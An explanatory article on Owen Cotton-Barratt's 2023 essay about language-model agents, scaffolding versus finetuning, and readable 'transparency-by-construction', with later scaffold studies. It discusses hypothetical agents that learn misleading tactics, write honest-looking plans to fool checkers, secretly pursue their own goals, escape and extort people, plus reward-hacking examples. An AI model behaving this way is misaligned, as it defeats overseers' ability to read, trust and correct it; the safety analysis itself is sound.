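# Owen Cotton-Barratt's "On the future of language models": a 2023 forecast of scaffolded agents

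## What does the essay say a language model is, and how far did it expect one to go?

*On the future of language models* is a long essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt (2023) about where AI systems based on language models are heading and what dangers they bring. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a document. Cotton-Barratt posted the essay on 20 December 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites whose members argue a good deal about the long-run effects of AI. He holds a doctorate in mathematics and used to work at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, the author page of a research organisation that carries his more recent articles. (Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, from May 2023, is a different forecast by a different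 author.)

Cotton-Barratt complained that too much work on AI risk treats "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, as a black box when making plans. He wanted to take one particular technology, ask what it is good at and why, and only then ask about strategy. He said he had thought hard about the subject but did no direct work with language models, and he expected readers to find holes in the essay.

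### The parts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model runs its network once, in what is called a forward pass, and produces the next token. To produce longer text, the software adds that token to the end and runs the network again. The network's behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights, which training repeatedly adjusts to improve the model's predictions.

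Cotton-Barratt uses "foundation model" to mean the simplest kind of language model, one that has learned only to continue text as its training data would. Given a question, it produces whatever would most probably follow that question in a document, which might be an answer or more questions.

Finetuning and scaffolding can make a language model more useful. Finetuning is further training that changes the model's weights to improve its performance on a chosen task. It requires some measure of success, and Cotton-Barratt uses the term to include reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of showing the model text to copy. Scaffolding is software around the model that feeds it prompts, passes its outputs to other tools and determines the next prompt, without changing the weights. A scaffold might have the model write a plan in stages, give each stage to a separate copy of the model,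 track progress, and let the copies browse the web or run code. Cotton-Barratt compares finetuning to on-the-job training and scaffolding to a good management structure.

Cotton-Barratt expected developers to use both scaffolding and finetuning. He thought it would be surprising if the simplest scaffold worked as well as any other, and more surprising still if a network selected for predicting human text was also the best among similar networks at working inside a scaffold. He lists these two techniques, along with imitation of people in the training text, as three possible sources of agency. One commenter thought the split too coarse, since finetuning a model to suggest proof steps that a computer then checks has little in common with finetuning it to run a business. Cotton-Barratt saw such cases as subcategories, though he granted that they might differ in agency.

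### Emulating human writing

Training rewards a foundation model for producing the kind of thing people write. The model doesn't need to learn efficiently, and these models take in vastly more text than a person could. Their knowledge of subjects such as physics and law comes from what people have written about them. Cotton-Barratt's central argument is therefore that language models emulate humanity's collective intelligence, whereas machine learning in general tries to reproduce the human ability to learn.

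He makes the idea more exact by setting up three predictors, each an approximation to the one before it:

- **WOmega** is the true distribution of human writing. It covers what people write in this world and what they would have written in nearby versions of it, including some slightly in the future. It is a thought experiment, and no network of realistic size could match it.
- **WText** is the best that ideal machine learning could do in practice, with only the text that exists, a network that is not astronomically large, and a finite amount of computing (he suggests everything now in existence, for a year).
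- **Wi** is an actual model, such as GPT-4. It has seen less text than WText and predicts even that text less well.

The essay describes a real model, Wi, as an "inebriated" version of the ideal one, WText, and stronger models as less drunk.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the human level is special for foundation models, because the material they emulate is at that level. People who expect AI to shoot past human ability often reason instead that nothing is special about the human level, so a system that improves quickly towards it will probably keep improving quickly beyond it. On his account, a model gets better at explaining physics by coming closer to how good explainers explain it, and it stops improving this way somewhere near the best of them. He therefore claims that extending the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to GPT-4 into the far-superhuman range is a mistake in principle. He also thought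 a relatively slow takeoff had become more likely, with several years of transformative growth (not weeks or months) before "truly wild things" happen. He exempts abilities that belong to the training process itself, such as skill at learning language or at generalising patterns, because the model does not copy those from anyone.

The slowdown near human level cannot come from the target, because WOmega is above human level. To predict the next words of a long letter well, a predictor needs a good model of the writer, and to do that for everyone, it needs models at least as rich as the people they represent. Cotton-Barratt partly acknowledges this problem, conceding that "prediction is harder than imitation" and that WOmega probably contains more knowledge than humanity has, for example about which untested scientific theories are plausible next steps. The slowdown therefore has to come from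 the limits of real networks and real data, or from the difficulty of getting the knowledge out.

One commenter pressed this point, saying that the limit of next-token prediction on human text is superintelligence, and credited the view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) had argued that April that a predictor may need to be much cleverer than the source of the text. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying primes, but predicting it from left to right means factoring the numbers. Similarly, the writer of a scientific paper's results section only had to report what happened, while a predictor would have to work it out beforehand. The argument also covers human error, since an actress who knows someone well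 enough to predict their slips and perform them on stage is not as error-prone as that person.

Cotton-Barratt replied that he meant a break in the trend line near human level, not a ceiling. On his account, the mechanism behind the earlier gains stops working there, and other mechanisms, probably somewhat slower ones, have to take over. This claim is weaker than "mistake in principle" might suggest, and it holds up better against the objection. Yudkowsky's examples show that training keeps rewarding improvement past human level, but not how quickly a real network improves there. One defender of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* granted in the comments on it that the best possible score on a task is little guide to the score a particular system will reach. *The Limit of Language Models* argues that text prediction scales to superintelligence, but it likewise cautions that a bound that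 exists in principle may never be reached in practice. Cotton-Barratt's position is also compatible with the sixth point in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), that human performance on a task is no upper bound on a model's, so long as finetuning and scaffolding count.

How hard it is to get the knowledge out matters at least as much. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, which its author recommended in the comments on Cotton-Barratt's essay, distinguishes a model's skill at prediction from the skill of the person it portrays ("foom" is slang for runaway self-improvement). A very large model might portray an average human better than any novelist or improvising actor could, but the human it portrays would still be average. The training text contains nothing by anyone far cleverer than the cleverest people, so nothing in its training would lead a foundation model to write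 as such a person would. The essay does allow for one gain. Groups of people write encyclopedia articles and scientific papers slowly, over many drafts, and a strong enough model could learn to produce text of that quality in a single pass, which no human can do.

Another commenter raised a stronger objection to the wording of the emulation argument. A network of the same design, trained on the output of weather stations, would learn to predict that output, and its accuracy would not depend on how well people can do so. The same is true of server logs, error traces and DNA sequences, and ordinary training data contains such things. *The Limit of Language Models* emphasizes this point, listing timestamps, database files and experiment records among the text from which a model could learn about the world directly. The point is correct, and for these kinds of text there is no human level at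 which progress would slow down. It is unclear how far skill at predicting server logs carries over to legal or strategic advice, where nearly all the examples come from people. Cotton-Barratt's argument holds only if it does not carry over very far.

### How much thinking fits into one token

Even a perfectly sober model would also be limited by how little it can work out in a single forward pass, which amounts to multiplying some large matrices together. A pass can look up a great deal of stored knowledge but do very little step-by-step reasoning. Cotton-Barratt compares this to how people do arithmetic. Most of us know without calculating that three sevens are 21, but we do long division step by step.

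So one can write questions that strong foundation models will predictably get wrong. His example is to give, immediately, the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. WOmega would probably get this right most of the time and WText almost never. (He adds that he would be surer of the example if the task were to find prime factors, in case there is a shortcut for remainders.) *LLMs and computation complexity* has a neater pair of examples, in which a model is prompted for either the word that completes "the United States of" or the result of applying SHA1, a standard scrambling function, 500 times in succession to a short string. The model spends the same amount of computation on each answer.

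Cotton-Barratt qualified this limit in several ways. A forward pass can use simple rules of thumb as well as memory, so the amount of new thinking is small but not zero. A model might also store extremely clever ideas and produce them when prompted, although someone or something would have had to think of them first. The limit also applies only to a single token, so a model could do a lot of thinking over many forward passes, provided that something divides up the problem and gives each pass the context it needs. He doubted that just letting a model write at length would achieve this. He thought chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, could help significantly because each written step indicates what to think about next. He thought scaffolding could help more generally.

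He also allowed that a network might have "missing cognitive moves", things human minds do that it cannot. Its design might not support the move, the move might not fit into a single pass through the network, or the network might have no way to learn it through training. Better designs or larger networks could remove any of these obstacles.

### Routes past human level

If emulation runs out near the human level, further progress has to come from somewhere else, and the candidates are the same two techniques.

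Finetuning can make a model better than people at tasks where success is easy to measure, because it trains the model to get results rather than to imitate human writing. Chess is one such task, since a computer can generate as many high-quality examples as needed. Cotton-Barratt expected a finetuned model to beat the intuitive play of top humans but perhaps lose to programs that search ahead, because a single forward pass leaves little room for search. Persuasive writing is another such task, if there is plenty of data on how an audience reacts. He guessed that for the near future finetuning alone would fail at "Build a company that will make a lot of money", for lack of data and sufficiently deep training. A commenter added two more promising areas, mathematical proofs that software such as Lean can check and programs that come with a good set of tests, and suggested that these might be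 broad enough to improve a model's reasoning in general.

Scaffolding improves a model's answers by letting it reflect. People's slow answers are often better than their snap judgements, but people are usually short of time, while it is easy to give a model more time to think. If a model's snap judgements are about as good as a person's, its considered answers could be better than most people ever manage. Models in 2023 already did better when told to think out loud, or when a scaffold ran them several times and took a vote among the answers. But reflection alone might not take models beyond what groups of people could do by working slowly and carefully.

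Runaway improvement requires each gain to help produce the next. Cotton-Barratt sketches how reflection could do this. A model thinks at length and produces better answers than usual, which become training data for the next model. That model can give answers of the same quality without the long thinking, so when it does think at length, it produces even better data. He likens this to the process that has made people of the 21st century smarter in many ways than people of the 11th. The loop works only if extra thinking keeps producing better answers more or less without limit. He thought humanity as a whole probably meets that condition and the models of 2023 probably did not.

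In the scaffolding loop, models write better scaffolds, which make them better at writing scaffolds. Cotton-Barratt argued that this loop has no fixed ceiling, because a scaffold could in principle contain any program, including a complete AI of the old hand-written kind. Whether the loop runs away depends on how much improvement each round of effort produces, and his guess, which he called "guesswork-y", was that it would not quite be enough. He was vaguer about finetuning, where better systems would gather better real-world data for the next round, and he doubted that this loop could run away. One commenter disagreed and saw data gathering as a leading candidate for the most important loop. Cotton-Barratt thought a mixture of the loops was most likely, along with faster chip development, and he allowed that some other kind of AI might overtake language models.

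### What one upgrade would cost

Cotton-Barratt estimated that the reflection loop would cost "of the order of $10B". Suppose GPT-4's training text came to a petabyte (a million billion bytes) and GPT-4 had to write that much new text. In mid-2023 OpenAI charged about $0.10 for 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words. If an English word and its space take up six bytes, ten cents bought 4,500 bytes, and a petabyte would cost about $22 billion, which agrees with his estimate. This covers only writing the text, not training a new model on it, and a corpus a tenth of the size would cost a tenth as much.

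Then come the corrections, all of them guesses in powers of ten:

| Correction | Effect on the price |
|---|---|
| Only part of the corpus needs replacing | Down, perhaps by several powers of ten |
| Text costs less to produce than OpenAI charges for it | Down, maybe by one |
| Growing demand makes computing more expensive | Up, maybe by one |
| Each sentence has to come out of long reflection | Up, perhaps by a few |

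The corrections roughly cancel, and Cotton-Barratt settled on $100 million to $100 billion per upgrade. This range spans a factor of a thousand, so it rules out very little. He guessed, with even less confidence, that one upgrade might be worth years or decades of human progress in how to think. By these estimates, what he called "the slow, boring path to superintelligence" could still deliver centuries of such progress in a year once it was working well.

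His sketch gives one price range for every upgrade. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* gives a reason to expect the price to rise. Using IQ as a rough scale, it supposes that a model could extrapolate from the human range to about 240 and would then need a fresh internet's worth of text written at that level. An agent 2.4 times as smart as the average person needs at least 2.4 times the computation for each word, and a model that can simulate it needs about 2.4 times as much text, so producing the new corpus would cost nearly six times as much as simulating the writing of the old one. If every further step were as large and the first upgrade cost $10 billion, the second would cost about $58 billion and the third more than $330 billion, unless computing became cheaper. Scientific papers would cost even more, because someone has to perform the experiments.

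A postscript to the essay makes an exception for mathematics, simulated physical tasks and perhaps coding. A computer can check answers in these areas quickly and with little compute, so models could generate good training data for themselves and become far better than humans. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this exception would not extend to general intelligence, and thought that vastly superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before comparable AI scientists.

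## Why did the essay want agency to come from scaffolding?

An agent here is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. Cotton-Barratt did not regard a foundation model as an agent, but people can build agents out of foundation models. In *On the future of language models*, he asks where the agency of these systems comes from, because he thought the answer mattered a lot for safety.

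### Imitation, selection and construction

A system could become agentic through imitation, because the training text is full of people pursuing goals and a prompt can lead the model to predict what one of them would do next. Developers who finetune a system to succeed at a task will probably also select for agency, since agency helps with most tasks. Developers can also build the agency themselves by writing a scaffold that gives the model an explicit goal, asks it for plans, and turns its answers into new prompts to carry out those plans. A real system may well combine all three.

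Cotton-Barratt called imitation "mostly a sideshow". He didn't expect it to produce especially competent agents unless people tried hard, and he thought an imitated agent might have a poor grasp of its situation. One commenter found this very puzzling, arguing that if developers can make models more reliable, imitated agents could be as competent as the most competent humans, and would run faster and more cheaply. Cotton-Barratt's own account of foundation models supports this point, since he expected their output to approach the best human work. The commenter added that humans are not safe either, because power corrupts, and gave the example of Joseph Stalin, whose aims did not fit the needs of Soviet citizens. But the commenter acknowledged that people understand human failings fairly well and have partial remedies for them, such as guilt, salaries and law enforcement.

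Selection, by contrast, "seems scary". A search for systems that perform well may find one with its own goals, which may not match what the search rewarded. AI safety researchers call this mesa-optimisation. Cotton-Barratt compares it to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who made a similar case for readable agents earlier in 2023, collected examples of small trained systems going wrong in related ways. One program, rewarded for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Another was trained to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When researchers moved it to a world with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The boat race program had a faulty reward,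 but the chest program failed because its training world never separated the goal of opening chests from the goal of collecting keys. Nobody could have found either mistake by reading the network's weights.

### What an overseer can read and change

Cotton-Barratt found constructed agency "promising" because its goals and plans exist as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's sample goal is to organise a Valentine's Day party. Suppose there are to be 30 guests and a budget of $600, and the scaffold works like this:

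1. It puts the goal into a prompt and asks the model for a plan. The model writes: find a room, order food, invite the guests.
2. It asks the model to criticise the plan. The model notes that the food order depends on how many people accept, and moves the invitations forward.
3. It gives a separate copy of the model a browser and the sub-task "Find a room for 30 people on 14 February for at most $250".
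4. The copy reports a room for $220. The scaffold records this and starts another copy on the invitations, with $380 left.

The goal, the plan, the criticism and each sub-task are written in ordinary English, so a person, or another model acting as a checker, can read them. If the plan included telling guests that a film star would attend, the checker could delete that line before any invitation was sent. Edits also affect later steps, because later prompts draw on the same text. If someone lowered the $250 to $150, the next copy would look for a cheaper room. Cotton-Barratt calls this "transparency-by-construction", which he describes as read-access to all the system's "conscious thoughts" and write-access to its goals. He expected a vast volume of text, but thought people could automate much of the checking.

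No one can read what happens inside the model when it writes the plan, but Cotton-Barratt argues that this process may be much less agent-like than the system as a whole. The limit on how much thinking fits into one forward pass supports this, since a scheme too complicated for a single pass has to go through the written text at some point. One commenter gave a concerted effort a better than 90% chance of producing safe scaffolded agents that could automate nearly all human-level alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The models in these agents would be unable to do any serious reasoning in a single pass about how to bring about an outcome.

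Now suppose the developers had first finetuned the model on thousands of party-planning jobs, with a reward for high attendance. It might have learned to fill the room by whatever means worked, including misleading invitations, while the written goal still mentioned only a party and a budget. If checkers had penalised dishonest plans during training, the model might also have learned to write plans that look honest. Deleting a line from the plan would then help little, because the tendency is in the weights. Cotton-Barratt worried about mixed systems for this reason. If the top-level agency comes from selection, the system may have incentives to misrepresent its own thoughts, which makes the readable text weaker evidence.

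Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a similar case, in which a future "GPT-10" has developed goals of its own and writes a party plan that secretly serves them. They thought this less pressing than it looks because nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, its weights don't change while the agent runs, and any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people can read it. A weaker, trusted model could also check every plan for danger. These arguments are much stronger for a model that has never trained inside a scaffold. A model finetuned as an agent has had ample opportunity to learn what its outputs do, and people can read the text in its memory without seeing its purpose.

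The two philosophers also put numbers on the benefit. They started from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, that implied about a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI once artificial general intelligence exists. The estimate multiplies four probabilities: 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, 0.65 that some systems then seek power, 0.4 that this permanently disempowers humanity, and 0.95 that the result is an existential catastrophe. Cutting the first and third by a factor of ten and halving the second lowers the total to about 0.05%. Halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter leaves 1.9%. The sizes of the cuts are illustrative, so the arithmetic mainly shows how quickly the total falls when one consideration lowers several factors at once. The cuts also reflect their belief that developers will choose readable agents.

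### What the norm would allow

Cotton-Barratt expected developers to keep whatever performed best, and so to select for agency without particularly meaning to. He recommended instead that, as far as possible, a system's high-level agency come only from its scaffold. He saw this as a complement to methods for catching dangerous systems, which he also wanted people to fund.

| Practice | Cotton-Barratt's tentative view |
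|---|---|
| Finetuning for helpful, truthful answers "in local ways" | Fine, and probably good |
| Finetuning for effectiveness at "holistic external things" | Not acceptable |
| Automated testing of scaffolds on a wide variety of tasks | Seems acceptable |
| Heavy automated testing of scaffolds on one task or a narrow cluster | Concerning |

The rows on scaffolds are there because scaffolds can become opaque too. If a program tries a million arrangements of prompts and keeps the one that sells the most insurance, that arrangement may succeed because a quirk of wording makes the model use high-pressure sales tactics, even though no message in the system mentions pressure. Testing on many different tasks makes it harder to select for agency towards one particular end. A commenter wanted a stricter rule, writing that using machine learning to optimise scaffolds "should be forbidden". The commenter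 feared losing the ability to interpret the agent and, more speculatively, creating a sentient being by accident.

The commenter who thought the division into scaffolding and finetuning too coarse had read only the essay's summary, and was pointing out that a model's opacity hardly matters when a computer checks every proof step. That is true, but Cotton-Barratt's norm doesn't forbid training a model to suggest proof steps, since that is about as local as a task can be. The norm is harder to apply to software. Rewarding a model for writing one function that passes its tests looks local, and rewarding it for running a software project for a month looks holistic, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them. Laboratories would need such a line to check whether others were following the norm.

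Cotton-Barratt thought such norms "might be within political reach" because scaffolding was "a pretty good substitute" for selected agency. The proposal depends almost entirely on that judgement. Companies might accept the norm if scaffolded agents perform about as well as trained ones, since they would give up little by following it. If scaffolded agents perform much worse, companies that follow the norm will fall behind those that don't. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI reported on its o1 model in 2024, makes nearly the same distinction. It accepts systems that call a model many times, as well as finetuning for helpfulness and alignment that doesn't dramatically raise capabilities. Its concern is reinforcement learning that makes the model itself more capable.

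### The bitter lesson

Cotton-Barratt raised the main objection to his own proposal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" from 70 years of AI research is that building human knowledge into a system helps for a while, but general methods that use more computation eventually do better. A scaffold designed by people is a way of building in human knowledge, so as computing grows cheaper, developers may instead train the whole system end to end for results, scaffold included. People might then be unable to understand the scaffold, and the copies of the model might drift from English into a more efficient way of communicating. Cotton-Barratt granted that a scaffolded agent optimised purely for performance would be unlikely to have transparent internals.

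Cotton-Barratt had several replies. Readable designs can use more computation too, because language models could propose scaffolds that people can follow, and a search could run over those alone. This might be faster than searching through every possible scaffold, since human language already contains a lot of knowledge about which structures tend to work. He pointed out that biological evolution settled on DNA and then built quickly on top of it, whether or not DNA was the best choice. Researchers could also insist on transparency and accept some loss of efficiency. If machines developed their own language, people could maintain translation tools. And if superintelligent systems needed thoughts that no human could follow, slightly weaker systems could audit them, and weaker ones could audit those, down to a level that people understand.

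The claim that a search over readable scaffolds may be faster is the only one that directly answers Sutton's argument. Insisting on transparency works only if someone pays for it, and a chain of auditors works only if every auditor is competent and honest. The comparison with DNA could also support the opposite conclusion, because lock-in preserves whatever came first. If the first agents to sell well are opaque, developers will build on those.

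### The dispute of July 2023

Nearly five months earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already discussed this on LessWrong in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), written at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Most of the post defends publishing what models can do, but it also describes language model agents as "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". When an agent works in steps that people understand, the model's guess about what a human would approve of affects every step. Better agents can also reach a given level of capability with a smaller model, which Christiano thought was less likely to be deceptive.

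The LessWrong user habryka doubted both claims. Splitting a task into parts did not yet improve performance on almost anything, habryka argued, and Auto-GPT, the best-known program of this kind, "does not actually work". habryka also did not expect future agents to stay readable, and thought the fastest route to capable agents was probably to train them end to end, using reinforcement learning on complicated game-like environments that teach long-term planning. habryka considered this among the worst ways AI could develop, because such agents would be hard to audit or align.

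Christiano, who offered to bet, expected the gaps between a model's snap judgements, its written reasoning and its performance with tools to keep widening, and end-to-end optimisation to make "at most marginal differences in efficacy". He was less sure that dividing a problem among copies of a model, each seeing only part of the context, would help about as much as chain of thought, and gave it a 50% chance. He also expected models trained by reinforcement learning on task performance to keep using steps that at least looked comprehensible to humans. Without being very confident, habryka predicted that end-to-end training would make a big difference and that written reasoning would become a less faithful record of how a model reached its answer.

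Another participant brought up Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had tested it with parts of the scaffold removed and found that those parts mattered. The reply was that Voyager was a good example, but that people outside the big labs build elaborate scaffolds perhaps because they can't retrain the models. OpenAI, on this view, would just use a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

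Christiano and habryka disagreed about whether end-to-end training would win, but neither held that it was the safe option. Cotton-Barratt expected developers to select for agency by default, as habryka did, but he also thought, like Christiano, that the readable alternative could compete.

### Eight risks and some first measures

Opaque agents are only one item on the essay's list of ways things could go badly:

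- **Early misaligned agents.** Agents able to copy themselves and survive on their own get loose and do damage, for instance by bribing and extorting people like an "AI-run mafia". More capable ones might later threaten a global catastrophe directly.
- **Many opaque agents.** Systems selected for performance take over executive roles, and a majority of power ends up with agents whose goals are subtly wrong.
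- **The wrong research automated first.** AI speeds up work on capabilities before it can speed up work on safety.
- **A vulnerable world.** Research makes some destructive technology broadly available.
- **A coercive singleton.** One actor, whether human, AI or an institution made of both, gains enough power to take control from everyone else.
- **Successor systems.** Some other kind of AI replaces language models and is much harder to make transparent.
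- **"Butlerian Jihad".** Fear of AI leads humanity to shut itself out of the best futures. (The name comes from the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.)
- **Flawed success.** AI causes no catastrophe, but people fail to build a good future anyway, perhaps by locking in the wrong values.

Cotton-Barratt declined to rank the eight risks, but wrote that he would not feel comfortable putting the risk of existential catastrophe from any of them below 1%. He used "existential catastrophe" broadly, since in the last two cases AI itself causes no catastrophe but the future falls short of what it could have been. He gave no total, though eight independent risks of exactly 1% would combine to a little under 8%. He used the 1% minimum to argue that each risk deserves serious attention and its own plan.

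The commenter who praised the essay most warmly liked this focus on specifics. They wrote that it is hard to judge whether an alignment plan would fail "when there's no actual plan to judge", and were puzzled that so few people discuss concrete routes. The commenter leaned towards thinking that faster progress on language model agents would be good, but distrusted that conclusion because the people most pessimistic about alignment had said so little about it.

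Cotton-Barratt described his proposed measures briefly and presented them as brainstorming. To guard against early misaligned agents, he suggested monitoring what models can do, agreeing not to deploy certain kinds of agent, restricting access to models so that outsiders can't easily build such agents, and making it hard for escaped agents to gain power. To avoid opaque agents, he suggested developing effective, transparent ones and establishing conventions against creating agents by finetuning. He also wanted research into interpreting the opaque systems that people build anyway, and training that instils honesty even where transparency fails. To keep the wrong research from coming first, he suggested choosing which fields to automate early and advancing those, perhaps through a centralised effort like the Manhattan Project, with conventions against automating the most frightening branches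 too soon.

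## Did scaffolding or training produce the agents of 2024 to 2026?

Mostly training did, although every one of these agents also runs inside a scaffold.

In 2023, people who built agents such as Auto-GPT usually took a finished chat model and wrote prompts telling it to plan, act and check its work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) divides the history of agent-building into four overlapping phases. Developers worked first on the wording of single prompts, then on what information to give the model at each step, and then on all the software around the model, now often called a harness. In the latest phase, they train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights by having models practise in interactive environments.

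OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released that September, briefly describes how OpenAI trains its reasoning models. Reinforcement learning teaches them to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and in the process they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

The scaffolds around such models can be simple. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes the next action. Anthropic's Claude Code is a similar loop, except that the main agent can start helper agents to search the code or plan next steps.

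Rewarding a model for completing whole tasks is mainly selection, one of Cotton-Barratt's three sources of agency. It comes close to the finetuning for "holistic external things" that he wanted to rule out. Imitation still provides the starting point, since the training begins with a model of human text, and the scaffold provides the loop and the tools.

### What a better scaffold adds

METR, the evaluation group formerly known as ARC Evals, checked in February 2026 whether the companies' own scaffolds beat its default ones. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop of acting and observing. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions and several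 more rate the proposals.

METR then compared the horizons on many random resamples of its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result. METR warned that its wrappers for the two products were rough, and that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present to respond.

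Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger effects. GAIA is a set of questions that require general assistants to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace registered predictions, then ran five models in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. In the second, the model wrote a full plan, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold.

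The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. It excludes attempts that a software fault may have spoiled.

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models this was true of the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus depended on its scaffold the most. (Opus's gap there is 14 points if the faulty attempts count as wrong answers.)

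There are two reasons to be cautious about the 28 points. First, Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs, so a scaffold that prompts the model to plan may be replacing something it would normally do by itself. Second, unlike the other two versions, the ReAct version had no text editor, and it had a web browser instead of a search tool. Both planning scaffolds helped Opus by similar amounts, so most of its gap comes from the comparison in which the tools also differed.

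Results on coding tasks are closer to METR's. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper by Vats and Golev for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

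*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison, with three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. Most of these combinations solved over 90% of the tasks, so neither a better scaffold nor a better model could raise the success rate much. Token use again varied more than success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

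These findings are compatible. A simple loop is enough when a trained model can reason at length, has a large token budget and works on code, where running the tests shows it what went wrong. The GAIA attempts were short, averaging about 4,800 tokens of output in ReAct on the harder questions, and the models ran without their usual reasoning. METR's result also compares one working scaffold with another, so it doesn't show that a model could work without a scaffold.

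Dan and colleagues also looked at how the agents spent their time, which is more direct evidence of whether their agency comes from the model or the scaffold. GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its time testing, building and checking code, whichever scaffold it ran in, while a model called Inkling spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching. These working habits came from the model, but how agents fail may depend more on the scaffold, since Vats and Golev saw the same scaffold-specific patterns of failure in both of their models.

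Cotton-Barratt's proposal depends on the judgement that scaffolding is "a pretty good substitute" for selected agency, and none of these studies tests it. They vary the scaffold around models that developers had already trained extensively. A proper test would take a model finetuned only to be helpful and truthful in local ways, give it the best scaffold anyone can design, and compare it with a trained agent in a simple loop. The coding results do support habryka, who in the 2023 dispute expected a lot of reinforcement learning and much simpler scaffolds.

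### Scaffolds written by models

Cotton-Barratt expected models to take over writing scaffolds, and they can now do this well. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. GPT-5.4-mini had to answer questions about what people in a described situation believe or want. Each builder got 195 sample questions with answers, tested a scaffold on them, studied the errors and revised the scaffold. On the full test of 3,900 questions, the best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91.

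Most of the gain came from taking work away from the weaker model. The builders moved unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sorted questions by type and enforced the format of the answers. On one of the four benchmarks, they found that fixed rules could exploit how the questions were constructed, so part of the improvement probably wouldn't carry over to other tasks. This fits Cotton-Barratt's remark that a scaffold can contain any program.

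The method also resembles a practice he found concerning, heavy automated testing of scaffolds on a narrow cluster of tasks. In this case, though, it produced code that people can read, and it didn't become a runaway loop because the builders didn't get better at building.

### Whether the gains stay in readable form

A scaffold's contribution is easy to identify only while it stays in the scaffold. Developers can record a scaffolded model at work and train a model on the records, so that it behaves the same way without the scaffold. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes a variant of this. A student model works in a plain scaffold while a second agent, using guidance from a better scaffold, corrects its steps as lightly as possible. The student then trains on the corrected runs.

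Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, measured how much of a scaffold's benefit remains when a model is trained to carry out the whole process itself. Their largest scaffold for competition mathematics made 85 calls to a small model with 1.7 billion weights. The model wrote 64 separate solutions, then merged them four at a time into 16, then 4, then one. It solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with the scaffold. Copies of the same model, trained to write out the whole process in one go, levelled off near 36%, keeping roughly two-fifths of the gain. A larger model with 4 billion weights, trained the same way, closed the remaining gap.

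Their explanation is that easy steps can add up to a computation that no single pass can perform. In a town with 100 junctions and many one-way streets, checking whether a street runs directly from one junction to another is a simple lookup. A scaffold that keeps a list of the junctions reached so far needs at most 10,000 lookups to find out whether any route leads from the station to the hospital. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, Gai and colleagues prove that a network of fixed depth cannot solve this problem for every map, even with a short chain of thought (one whose length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size). This result gives a precise version of the limit that Cotton-Barratt described informally, on how much thinking fits into one forward pass.

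The scaffold's gains therefore don't pass fully into a model of the same size. But laboratories keep making models larger and chains of thought longer, and either change can close the gap. In one of the arithmetic experiments, a model trained to write out at least 19 steps of a 20-step calculation did as well without its scaffold as with it. People can still read, at least in principle, the reasoning that moves from the scaffold into a longer chain of thought, but not the reasoning that moves into a larger network.

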